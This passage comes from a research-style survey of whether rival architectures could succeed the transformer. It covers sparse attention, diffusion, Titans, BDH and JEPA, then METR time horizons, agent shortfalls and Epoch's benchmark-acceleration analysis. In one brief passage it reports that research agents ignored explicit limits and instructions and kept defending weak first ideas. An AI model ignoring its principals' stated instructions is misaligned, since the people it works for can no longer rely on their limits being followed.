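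The most useful outside test is by Appen, a company that evaluates other firms' models. In *Benchmarking Subquadratic's latest model & SSA Kernel*, Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026) timed SSA on texts from 128,000 to a million tokens. When the text was eight times longer, SSA took 7.95 times as long to run, while FlashAttention-2, a standard program for dense attention, took 66.55 times as long. At a million tokens, SSA took 381 milliseconds and FlashAttention-2 took 21.4 seconds, 56 times as long.

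These timings are strong evidence that running time grows linearly with the number of tokens, as long as they include the selection step. If a quadratic step had taken even 1% of the time at 128,000 tokens, the total would have grown by a factor of about 8.6. The 56-fold figure is less informative because FlashAttention-2 is an old baseline for the new Nvidia chips in the test, and because much of a model's running time goes to work other than attention.

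In the same tests, the model's retrieval was less consistent. It found a single needle in 128,000 tokens every time, but its accuracy fell to 68% on the hardest task with several keys. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh say that all architectures get worse on such tasks, but they give no scores for another model under the same conditions. On MRCR v2, a test of finding several related items in a long text, Subquadratic reported 83 for a research model and 65.9 for the production model that a third party had checked. GPT-5.5 scored 74, so Subquadratic's launch claim to beat GPT-5.5 did not hold for the production model.

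A second Appen test, which Subquadratic commissioned, supports part of the claim about 12 million tokens. *Putting SubQ 1.1 Small Preview to the Test on Long-Context Retrieval* (Sinanan-Singh and Rabbani, 2026) reports 98% accuracy at 6 and 12 million tokens. The model missed one of 50 samples at each length, so the true rate at each could plausibly be as low as 89%. The test also used the easiest kind of retrieval task, finding a single needle, and a "nano" variant of the model at the two longest lengths. It showed that the model could locate a fact in 12 million tokens, but it didn't test the harder task of reasoning over them.

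Ramirez and colleagues report that they built SubQ by replacing the dense attention in an existing open-weight model and continuing its training, mostly on texts of a million tokens. SubQ therefore inherited much of its general ability from a transformer, and its benchmark scores can't show how well SSA learns at equal compute. The Next Web's *A startup says it cracked the maths bottleneck holding back AI* quotes the former OpenAI researcher Will Depue, who thought that the company might have built something useful but that the public evidence did not justify its larger claim.

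On office work in finance, which is closer to open-ended work, SubQ scored 13% on AutomationBench in the company's own report. GPT-5.5 scored 18% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16%. SubQ's ability to read very long texts did not by itself make it a better agent than the leading models.

The commercial model that followed in December, SubQ Savant, has a window of 4 million tokens rather than 12 million. Subquadratic's *Introducing SubQ Savant, an Ultra-Long Context Reasoning Model* (2026) reports a score of 92.6% on RULER at 4 million tokens. Savant takes 10.3 seconds to begin answering a prompt of a million tokens and 45 seconds for one of 4 million, so the whole system's delay grows only slightly faster than the prompt's length. In the company's tests, Savant scored 66.4% on the software benchmark DeepSWE, almost level with OpenAI's smaller GPT-6 Luna and below Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at 71.0%.

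Subquadratic's SubQ still finds information by attending to stored tokens, so it changes one component of the transformer and is not a successor, although the company's chief executive, Justin Dangel, told The Next Web that nobody would be building on transformers in a few years. Its advantage is speed on very long texts. If its method of selecting tokens works as well as the company says, it is a real improvement in how compute grows with text length, but the tests do not show that SubQ learns more from the same compute.

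### Diffusion language models

Ordinary language models write one token at a time, from left to right. A diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds. In the common masked version, training hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model predicts them from the tokens on both sides. To write 100 tokens, the model predicts all 100 at once, keeps the predictions to which it assigns the highest probability, and predicts the rest again. If ten rounds are enough, it makes ten passes through the network, where an ordinary model would make a hundred.

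Tokens chosen in the same round can conflict. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" both fit a gap, the model may pick "New" for the first blank and "Angeles" for the second. More rounds reduce such errors but use up the time saved. Each pass also recomputes many positions, and the ordinary key-value cache doesn't work without changes.

Inception Labs released Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion reasoning model, in February 2026 and advertised about 1,000 tokens a second on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The company has not published a comparison with an ordinary model trained on the same data and compute. In a controlled 2024 study, Shen Nie and colleagues found that masked diffusion models improved with scale at about the same rate as ordinary ones but needed roughly 16 times as much compute to reach the same loss. Later experiments found that diffusion models overtake ordinary ones when trained many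 times on the same small body of text, which could become important if developers run short of data.

Diffusion is a new way to train language models and generate text, and it usually keeps the transformer as the network that makes the predictions. Its demonstrated advantage is speed, but at equal compute and with plenty of data, diffusion models have so far learned less than autoregressive ones.

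### Memory that changes during use

Titans, which Google researchers introduced at the end of 2024, replaces the fixed update rule of a recurrent layer with a small neural network that continues to train while the model reads. For each token, the model computes a key k and a value v and measures how badly the memory network M predicts one from the other:

error = ‖M(k) − v‖².

It then changes M's weights in the direction that reduces the error. The more surprising a token is, the larger the error and the resulting change, so predictable tokens barely alter the weights. One addition carries the effect of a surprise over to the next few tokens, and another lets old contents fade.

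This update is similar to the one the hybrids use. If M is a single table and the model takes one gradient step on half the squared error, the update is the Gated DeltaNet rule without the fading. Titans generalises that rule to a memory with several layers, which can store more complicated associations but is harder to run in parallel.

"Titans: Learning to Memorize at Test Time" compares models of up to 760 million parameters with transformers and recurrent networks of similar size on the same data. The Titans models had lower loss and could find a planted fact in texts of more than 2 million tokens. An outside team that rebuilt the design in 2025 found that its memory module helped but the whole model did not always beat established baselines. The main versions keep some attention, which makes them hybrids. Their likely benefit is better recall from a memory of limited size.

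Nested Learning, published in November 2025 by a Google team with some of the same members, extends the idea to several update speeds. Its test model, Hope, has a chain of memory blocks, some of which update every few tokens and others only after long stretches. The fast blocks can adapt to the current conversation while the slow ones retain what keeps recurring. In the team's own tests, Hope had lower loss than a transformer at sizes up to 1.3 billion parameters.

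Of these designs, Nested Learning comes closest to the on-the-job learning that open-ended work requires. But Titans, which updates its memory during a text, starts each new text with the same initial memory, so it does not yet learn continually. To make the changes last, a developer would have to save them for each user or task and prevent new lessons from erasing old ones. Tests at about a billion parameters over limited texts can't show whether that works over months.

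### BDH

The startup Pathway describes its Dragon Hatchling (BDH) as a link between transformers and the brain. BDH is modeled as a network of neurons, with its short-term memory stored in the strengths of their connections. When two neurons are active one after the other, the connection between them gets stronger. Only a few percent of neurons are active at any moment. In the version that runs on ordinary chips, this design becomes a form of linear attention with very wide vectors that are mostly zeros. In its first paper, from 2025, Pathway found that BDH performed about as well as a GPT-2-style transformer at sizes from 10 million to 1 billion parameters.

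In August 2026 the company presented BDH-CQ, which has 150 million parameters and scored almost 30% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. That is high for a model of this size, but Samsung's Tiny Recursive Model, which uses attention and has only 7 million parameters, had scored about 45% in October 2025. The training and test conditions of such small models vary, so the two scores can't be used to rank the designs. They do show that a good puzzle score from a small network isn't evidence of a new architecture. BDH is a candidate successor in the strict sense, but so far it has only been shown to match an old kind of transformer, and there is no large matched test of its capability at equal compute.

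### JEPA world models

LeCun's JEPA programme aims to build a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will develop and how an action will change it. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. An encoder network turns the visible parts of a clip into vectors. A predictor estimates the vectors for the hidden parts, and training reduces the difference between the estimated and actual vectors.

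The model could make perfect predictions without learning anything useful if its encoder gave every clip the same vector. V-JEPA 2 avoids this by taking its targets from a second encoder, a slowly updated copy of the first that isn't trained directly on the prediction error.

To control a robot arm, Meta's researchers trained the model further on about 62 hours of robot video paired with the matching movements. The system then predicted the results of many possible movements as vectors and chose the movement whose vectors were closest to those of a picture of the goal. In laboratories that did not appear in the training data, it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in about 65% to 80% of attempts.

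V-JEPA 2's results are evidence of a capability, planning physical movements, that language models don't get directly from text. Its encoder and predictor are both transformers, so the results aren't evidence against the transformer. JEPA changes the training objective, and nobody has compared it with a language model at equal compute on long office or research tasks.

### The hardware lottery

One explanation for the lack of a successor is that rivals never got a fair chance. In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often win because they suit the available chips and software, not because they are better. Today's AI chips are fastest at multiplying large, dense tables of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. The transformer's success led engineers to write better software for attention and chip makers to design for transformers, which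 made it harder for other architectures to compete. A rival that needs fewer operations can still run more slowly if those operations are small, irregular or sequential.

Experience with hybrids supports part of this. MiniMax went back to full attention partly because of immature software. Moonshot had to write a new way of reusing stored prompts before it could serve KDA cheaply, and Subquadratic had to adapt the standard methods for splitting long texts across chips.

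The usual reply is that a rival must still scale on existing chips, because laboratories have no others on which to train frontier models. Gu and Dao designed Mamba-2 so that most of its work is matrix multiplication, which these chips do quickly, and Olmo Hybrid trained slightly faster than Olmo 3 in early tests. Recurrent layers evidently could spread once someone found a form that suited the hardware. Hardware remains a serious obstacle for designs that have no such form, including networks whose steps must run one after another.

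Researchers can partly separate the two explanations by measuring loss against the number of operations as well as against training time. A design that reaches the same loss with fewer operations but in more time may be poorly suited to the hardware. If it needs more of both, the hardware can't explain the extra operations. It also matters how quickly a rival's advantage grows with compute. Suppose a rival matches the transformer per operation but runs five times more slowly on present chips. If its advantage then grew by a factor of 1.9 for each tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's did over the LSTM, it would make up the deficit after about a 300-fold increase. An equally slow rival with only a fixed twofold saving, like that of the best hybrids, would not catch up unless the chips changed.

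## Where agents fall short, and whether architecture is the cause

No rival to the transformer has yet produced an agent clearly better than the leading models, so the case for a successor rests largely on what current agents fail to do. Test results from autumn 2026 differ on how much they fail to do. In some tests, agents finish jobs that would take a skilled person more than three working days. In others, based on everyday research and office work, models of the same generation don't meet the standard of a competent employee on any task.

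### Time horizons

The research nonprofit METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in the time a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. Agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results, in essence

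P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and k sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the time horizon.

METR (2026) reported in January that the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the recent doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same tasks.

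A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent can do any 27-hour job. The people who set the times were new to each task, and someone who knew the project could have been much quicker. Most tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with a clear goal and a program to check the answer. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. It always solved about a third of the tasks near that length, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

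Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that mistakes in these tasks rarely have consequences and that agents never have to coordinate or compete with anyone. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar, and attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters rather than larger models. The estimates for long horizons are also imprecise. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) gives a range of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. These are good reasons not to read the horizon as a measure of general ability, but they don't explain away its growth.

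### The same agents inside AI companies

*The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, compares such horizons with data on the jobs that staff at OpenAI and Google give their agents. In Naam's analysis, the agents succeed 80% of the time only on jobs of up to about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible requests and for broken tools. METR-style estimates, which Naam derives from the models' general benchmark scores, are about nine hours and six hours respectively, or 33 and 41 times longer.

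OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives estimated success rates for two lengths of research task. Fitting METR's kind of curve through the midpoints of those two ranges gives rough horizons for each month:

| | Success on 2–4 hour tasks | Success on 4–8 hour tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

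The 80% figures are only a rough guide, because they lie far outside the measured range and a curve with two adjustable numbers always fits two points. In seven months the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, while the 80% horizon grew by less than a third. Even with that caveat, agents seem to have improved much faster at finishing long jobs some of the time than at finishing short ones reliably.

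Most of the 33-fold gap may come from how the two measures count time. Naam reports that METR estimated experts in a field could be up to ten times as fast as the people it timed. Correcting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of about threefold at OpenAI and fourfold at Google. Messier tasks and stricter judges could well explain that remaining gap, since METR found that agents' scores drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

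Naam also argues that the gap is widening, but this is harder to establish because researchers change what they delegate as the agents improve. OpenAI warned that a changing mix of tasks may explain part of the rise in success, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). The figures understate progress if staff now delegate harder jobs, but overstate it if they have learned which jobs to avoid.

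The success rates of OpenAI's agents also vary greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. The rates were 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building training environments, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). A program can test much of the code for running models, so poor judgment about open questions can't be the only problem.

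### Work that needs judgment

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as graphic design and planning a research project. The models had to gather context and use tools, and the researchers graded the results by the standard they apply to human work. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

The November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), covered six models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly level on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. None of the six met the full employee standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and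 had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, so self-checking is a weak remedy.

Agents look much stronger on research tasks that a program can score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several evaluations in which agents beat human experts, on tasks that included improving the training of a GPT-2-sized model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. Each task had a fixed measure of success, so the agent could try many changes and keep whatever raised the score.

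Kirgis and colleagues ran a test without such a score, giving the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for chips, and web access. It had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and the researchers who had spent months on the same question graded it. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

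The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample. Both models are older than Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but their age probably doesn't explain the failure. In its November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, among other tasks, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

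A better explanation is that the tests leave different decisions to the agent. When a program scores every attempt, the agent has a fixed goal and soon learns whether it is getting closer. An agent writing a paper must also decide which evidence would settle the question, whether a negative result means anything, and when the work is good enough. Models now appear very good at searching for an answer but much worse at deciding what counts as a good one.

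### Architecture or training

Several prominent researchers think further scaling won't close these gaps, but they disagree about the cause. Zhang Xiangyu, chief scientist of the Chinese company StepFun, and Llion Jones, one of the transformer's eight inventors, blame the structure of the network. Ilya Sutskever blames the way models learn and has not publicly singled out attention. Jerry Tworek, who worked on reasoning models at OpenAI until January 2026, mainly complains that models can't learn from failure, though he has also called for work on other architectures.

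Yann LeCun wants to replace next-word prediction with a different objective and to add a world model. Meta's V-JEPA 2, which follows this approach, is built from transformers, so his objection is more to how models are trained and how their parts fit together than to attention. LeCun, Sutskever, Jones and Tworek have expertise, but they also have a financial interest, since each has founded or co-founded a company that pursues other approaches.

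### Learning on the job

In a podcast interview in January 2026, Tworek said that a model has no good way to update its knowledge from failing at a problem, and that he would not call a system generally intelligent until it could get itself unstuck. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that a superintelligent system might be more like a very quick student who learns each job after starting it than like a finished worker.

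The argument for a new design is that a neural network keeps all its skills in the same weights. If a developer trains an agent on files from a month's work at a law firm, the agent may pick up the firm's style but get worse at arithmetic, because the training changes weights that the old skills depend on. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s. A design with separate fast and slow memories, such as Google's Nested Learning, might keep new lessons from overwriting old ones.

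Attention doesn't require a model's weights to stay frozen after training. Developers freeze them partly because a separate copy for every customer would be expensive to run, and because a model that keeps changing would need repeated safety tests. They could instead train a small set of extra weights for each customer and leave the main ones alone, or mix old material into the new training. A written note is enough for many lessons, such as a client's preference for invoices in euros. Notes work less well for skills that are hard to put into words, such as an editor's feel for what a particular magazine will print.

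The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviews never recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched those the human graders made later. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings and continuing in the same direction. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, two of the researchers say their team disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their first beliefs. Either way, the agents had the feedback and failed to act on it, so a better memory would not obviously have helped.

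To tell the explanations apart, researchers could run three systems for 60 days in a simulated accounting firm. The agents would learn the firm's rules only from corrections, and some rules would change halfway through. One transformer would keep its weights frozen and write notes. An identical one would also train a small set of extra weights each night. The third system, pretrained on the same data with the same compute, would have a memory designed to change during use. On the last day, researchers would test all three on new cases and on their old skills.

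If nightly training did as well as the new design, agents would be missing a training method. If both transformers stopped improving after two weeks while the third system kept learning and forgot nothing, architecture would be the more likely cause. The systems would need equal compute for their updates, or the effect of extra compute could be mistaken for that of a better design.

### Learning from few examples

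A teenager in Florida needs 50 supervised hours at the wheel before taking a driving test. The news site Transformer contrasts this with Waymo's driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles on roads and billions in simulation and still sometimes drives in circles for no clear reason. LeCun has often made a similar comparison in lectures. In about 16,000 waking hours, a four-year-old has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. That is about as much data as the text used to train a large language model, yet the child understands the physical world far better. He concludes that predicting words is the wrong way to learn how the world works.

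In the same interview with Patel, Sutskever argues that models generalize worse than people. He compares today's models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique. Another student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well will probably have the better career. Evolution had millions of years to prepare people to see and walk, which might explain why they learn those skills so quickly. But people also learn programming from little data, and evolution can't have prepared them for that, so Sutskever suspects that they have a better way of learning.

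Defenders of present methods answer that pretraining stands in for both evolution and schooling, and that the fair comparison is how quickly a trained model learns something new. The gap between models and people on that measure has narrowed sharply. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out the rules and goal by acting. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 99.9%, and the model needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. MindStudio notes that the model ran with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart ran without one. The score therefore overstates the improvement over those models, though the comparison with people still counts.

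LeCun's argument about the physical world has also lost some force. On RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, against 27.6% for its predecessor. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, it beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Anthropic says its robot skills extend to tasks it was never explicitly trained on. But a simulation is easier to handle than a real kitchen, and a general model still needs far more training data than a child gets growing up.

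The argument still holds on one point: transformers need far more data to learn than people do. A person hears perhaps 100 million words while growing up. Olmo 3 trained on about 6 trillion tokens, roughly 60,000 times as many. The best matched comparison of architectures found that a hybrid needs about 1.8 times less data than a transformer, which would still leave a gap of roughly 33,000 times. In the BabyLM competition, which limits entrants to 100 million words or fewer, the winning models of 2023 and 2024 were both modified transformers, and the 2024 winner owed its success largely to combining two training objectives. If people do have a better way of learning, no published architecture has reproduced it.

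An experiment with four models could help distinguish between LeCun's and Sutskever's explanations. Researchers would train a transformer and a rival design, each once to predict the next token and once with a new objective such as JEPA's. They would train all four on the same video and text, in amounts ranging from what a child takes in to a thousand times as much, and then measure how many examples each needs to learn an unfamiliar task. If the new objective cut that number equally in both designs, researchers could keep the transformer. If the rival needed fewer examples under both objectives and its lead grew with the amount of training data, the transformer's architecture would be at fault.

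### Memory over weeks

An agent that reads and writes 50 tokens a second processes 1.4 million tokens in an eight-hour day, so it fills a million-token context window before the first day ends. Anything that no longer fits has to be kept in notes or files.

Zhang argued in a talk in late 2025 that the transformer can't support the next generation of agents, which would have to handle an unlimited stream of experience. He said that models become noticeably less intelligent as the context fills, long before they reach the advertised limit. He attributed the problem to the direction in which information flows. Each layer can use only what lower layers have computed for earlier tokens, so a result computed in the top layer at one token can reach the bottom layers at the next only through the token the model writes.

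Each token can pass on only a little information. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, one token carries at most 17 bits, while the vector used to produce it takes up 131,072 bits in a model 8,192 numbers wide at 2 bytes a number. The model can write out its conclusions at length, but it has to predict which ones will matter later.

The usual reply is that notes and teams of agents already work. Anthropic describes an experiment in which Fable 5.2 started from an empty folder and coordinated more than 1,000 subagents for eight days to produce an operating system that starts on a laptop and has its own drivers, windows and installer. No context window could have held all that work, so the project's files had to serve as shared memory. Operating systems suit this approach because textbooks describe them in detail and a program that fails to start reveals a mistake at once. An agent that deals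 with a difficult client for a year has neither such detailed guidance nor such quick feedback.

Many failures that look like forgetting involve very little information, and a larger memory doesn't help an agent that fails to consult the one it has. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues ignored explicit limits on the length of the paper and instructions about how long to explore, all of which would fit on one page. ShellBench tests agents on personal tasks in a simulated world of emails, calendars and receipts. Agents there similarly failed to allow for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*.

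Researchers could distinguish failures of storage from failures of judgment by giving an agent perfect notes. The agent would work on a simulated four-week project in which details from the first week mattered in the fourth. It would write its own notes in one condition, use notes written by a person who knew what was coming in another, and have the whole record in its context but no notes in a third. If the agent succeeded only with the person's notes, it would need better training in what to write down. If it failed even with those, while a recurrent or hybrid model with the same training succeeded, Zhang would have a strong case.

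GPT-6 Astra is the best hint that he is partly right. Latent Space, a newsletter with early access to the model, calls it "lightly looped". Looping means running some layers more than once, which gives a model more sequential steps without making it write anything. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without written reasoning and found that its 50% horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. The model improved most clearly on tasks that require one step after another, such as following a chain of lookups.

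More sequential depth would produce exactly this pattern, but more pretraining might too. In its launch post, OpenAI credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and doesn't mention loops. If looping is responsible, the advance came from changing the transformer while keeping attention. That change would partly address Zhang's complaint about information flow, but not the one about memory over weeks.

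### Choosing good problems

Jones's objection stems from how networks represent what they learn. On the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in late 2025, he used the example of two interlocking spirals of dots that a network has to tell apart. An ordinary network separates them with many short straight edges. It classifies the dots correctly but doesn't represent the spiral shape, so it makes mistakes beyond where the dots end. A network that represented the curve itself could continue it. Jones suspects that large models have the same weakness on a larger scale.

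Applied to research, the argument would be that a good new problem lies just beyond what anyone has written down, where patched-together knowledge fails. Jones was talking about representation in general, and going from two spirals to scientific taste is a large extrapolation. But the argument is consistent with Epoch's tests, in which the models kept reusing existing ideas.

People still make most of the important choices at the laboratories. OpenAI's staff credited humans with every core idea they named in the pretraining of GPT-6 Astra, Infobae reports. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher said it had supplied key insights. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that agents rarely did high-level planning in OpenAI's data up to August.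 Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) concludes that it cannot yet do so.

Training offers a simpler explanation than representation. Reinforcement learning needs a score, and whether a research direction was worth choosing may not become clear for years. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. One OpenAI researcher said that people still judge ideas better than agents do, but had no confidence that this would last. Agents went from contributing no core ideas to contributing a few between two releases in the same autumn, which gives some reason for that doubt, although this account relies on the memories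 of a handful of people.

Old research proposals could supply the missing score. Researchers would collect several thousand from before a certain date, along with their outcomes, and train a model to rank them. They would then test the model on later proposals and have experts judge new problems it suggested, without knowing the source. They would do the same with a rival design that had the same pretraining. If the transformer's suggestions improved steadily as it was trained on more outcomes, it had only lacked the right training. If Jones is right, the transformer would get better at ranking familiar kinds of proposal but fail on those unlike anything in the training set, while a design with better representations would still rank them well.

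### How much to attribute to architecture

Agents can improve a great deal without any change to the network. The software around a model controls what it sees and which tools it can use. On ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% with one set of software and 38.1% with another. GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.2 with the first set and lost to it with the second. The models' weights stayed the same, so neither architecture nor training can explain these changes.

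Successive releases provide similar but weaker evidence. On Epoch's own work, Anthropic's best score rose from 65% to 82% between the October and November reports. Anthropic doesn't publish its architectures, so a new design could have caused the rise. More training of the same kind is a more likely cause, because developers rarely rebuild a network for a minor release.

Architecture probably explains only a small part of the shortfall on work that lasts hours or days. Differences in context explain much of the gap between METR's time horizons and everyday use, and the most common failures, such as ignoring a stated limit or defending a weak first idea, involve information the agent already has. An architectural flaw could still make these failures hard to train away. But models have been improving quickly on most of these tests, and a hard architectural limit would more likely make progress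 stall.

It is not known how much architecture contributes to agents' shortcomings on work that lasts months. The agents described here ran for eight days at most, and no matched comparison has yet tested a transformer against a rival architecture on a long job that required both to keep learning. The strongest remaining case for a new design is therefore learning on the job. The case is weaker for learning from few examples, and much weaker for choosing problems, where the lack of a training signal is enough to explain the shortfall for now.

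## Changes of pace in benchmark results

If a successor to the transformer made AI systems improve faster, benchmark scores should eventually show it. A single benchmark is a poor measure of this because it covers only a narrow range of ability. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was far more capable. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both get nearly full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Analysts therefore combine many benchmarks into one index and check whether it has started to rise faster.

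### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The best-known such index is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method behind it, which assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D)), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. On two invented benchmarks with α = 2 and difficulties of 0 and 2, a model with a capability of 1 would score 88% and 12%, and a model with a capability of 2 would score 98% and 50%. The same gain in capability adds 10 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 38 on the harder one, so raw scores are a poor guide to the pace of progress.

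A program finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the published scores. The paper used 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through the benchmarks they share with other models, much as a chess federation can use common opponents to rank two players who have never met. The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

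The formula doesn't fix the zero point or the size of a unit. Adding 5 to every C and every D, for example, changes no prediction. The ECI therefore sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025).

### Testing for a bend

The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is the best test case for these methods, because it is widely seen as an important change. Epoch AI took the 17 models that set a new ECI record between December 2021 and December 2025 and fitted two straight lines that meet at a bend. It tested 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one with the smallest error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 afterwards, an acceleration that Epoch rounds to 90%. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found an acceleration of 40% in October 2024.

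A bent line always fits the data at least as well as a straight one because it has more adjustable numbers, so statisticians use scores that penalize each extra number. On one such score, the bent line had about 13 times as much support as the straight one, and on a stricter score it had about 6 times as much. When the researchers resampled the data at random 2,000 times, the bent line did better on the stricter score in about 80% of cases. They estimated a speed-up of 1.3 to 3.1 times, starting between March 2023 and August 2024.

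A harder test for a curve is to predict results it was not fitted to. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran this test on four measures: the ECI, METR's horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It then measured how far each curve's predictions were from the results of the next six months, added one more model to the fitted data, and repeated the process.

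On the first three measures, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. The reasoning line started with a jump and then rose two to three times as fast as the other. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the test supports an acceleration over steady progress but doesn't show that it was sudden. The split also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because the researchers already knew how well reasoning models had done when they chose to test it.

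A single straight line predicted WeirdML results best. That test allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not trained for. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so the speed-up may be smaller on open-ended work.

### A bend that came too early

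The estimated date of the change in pace fits poorly with the usual explanation, that reasoning models caused it. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, three weeks after the end of Epoch's date range for the change.

The fitting method may be part of the explanation. It requires the two lines to meet, so it can't show a sudden jump and has to start the steeper climb early instead. Epoch AI's September 2026 update fits separate lines that don't have to meet, with slopes of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was already 4.7 points higher. Extended backwards, the two lines cross in early February 2024. A jump in September 2024 followed by a steeper climb could therefore look like a bend seven months earlier, when nothing in particular had happened.

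The scores in the same update also suggest another answer. GPT-4 set the record in March 2023 and kept it for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus beat it by 0.3 points. Over the following year, the best score of a non-reasoning model rose by 11.1 points, nearly as fast as the trend for reasoning models. The average of 6 points a year therefore combines a year of almost no gain with a year of rapid gain.

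Either GPT-4 was so far ahead of its time that the next year looked slow, or non-reasoning models were also improving faster. Epoch warns that reasoning and non-reasoning models are hard to separate cleanly, because developers made three changes within a few months of one another: they increased reinforcement learning, let models compute for longer before answering, and taught them to write out their reasoning. Epoch counts every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, which leaves no comparison group.

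### What reasoning was worth in compute

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, by Ho and Berg (2025), estimates the compute-equivalent gain of a reasoning model over the ordinary model it was built from, without relying on trends over time.

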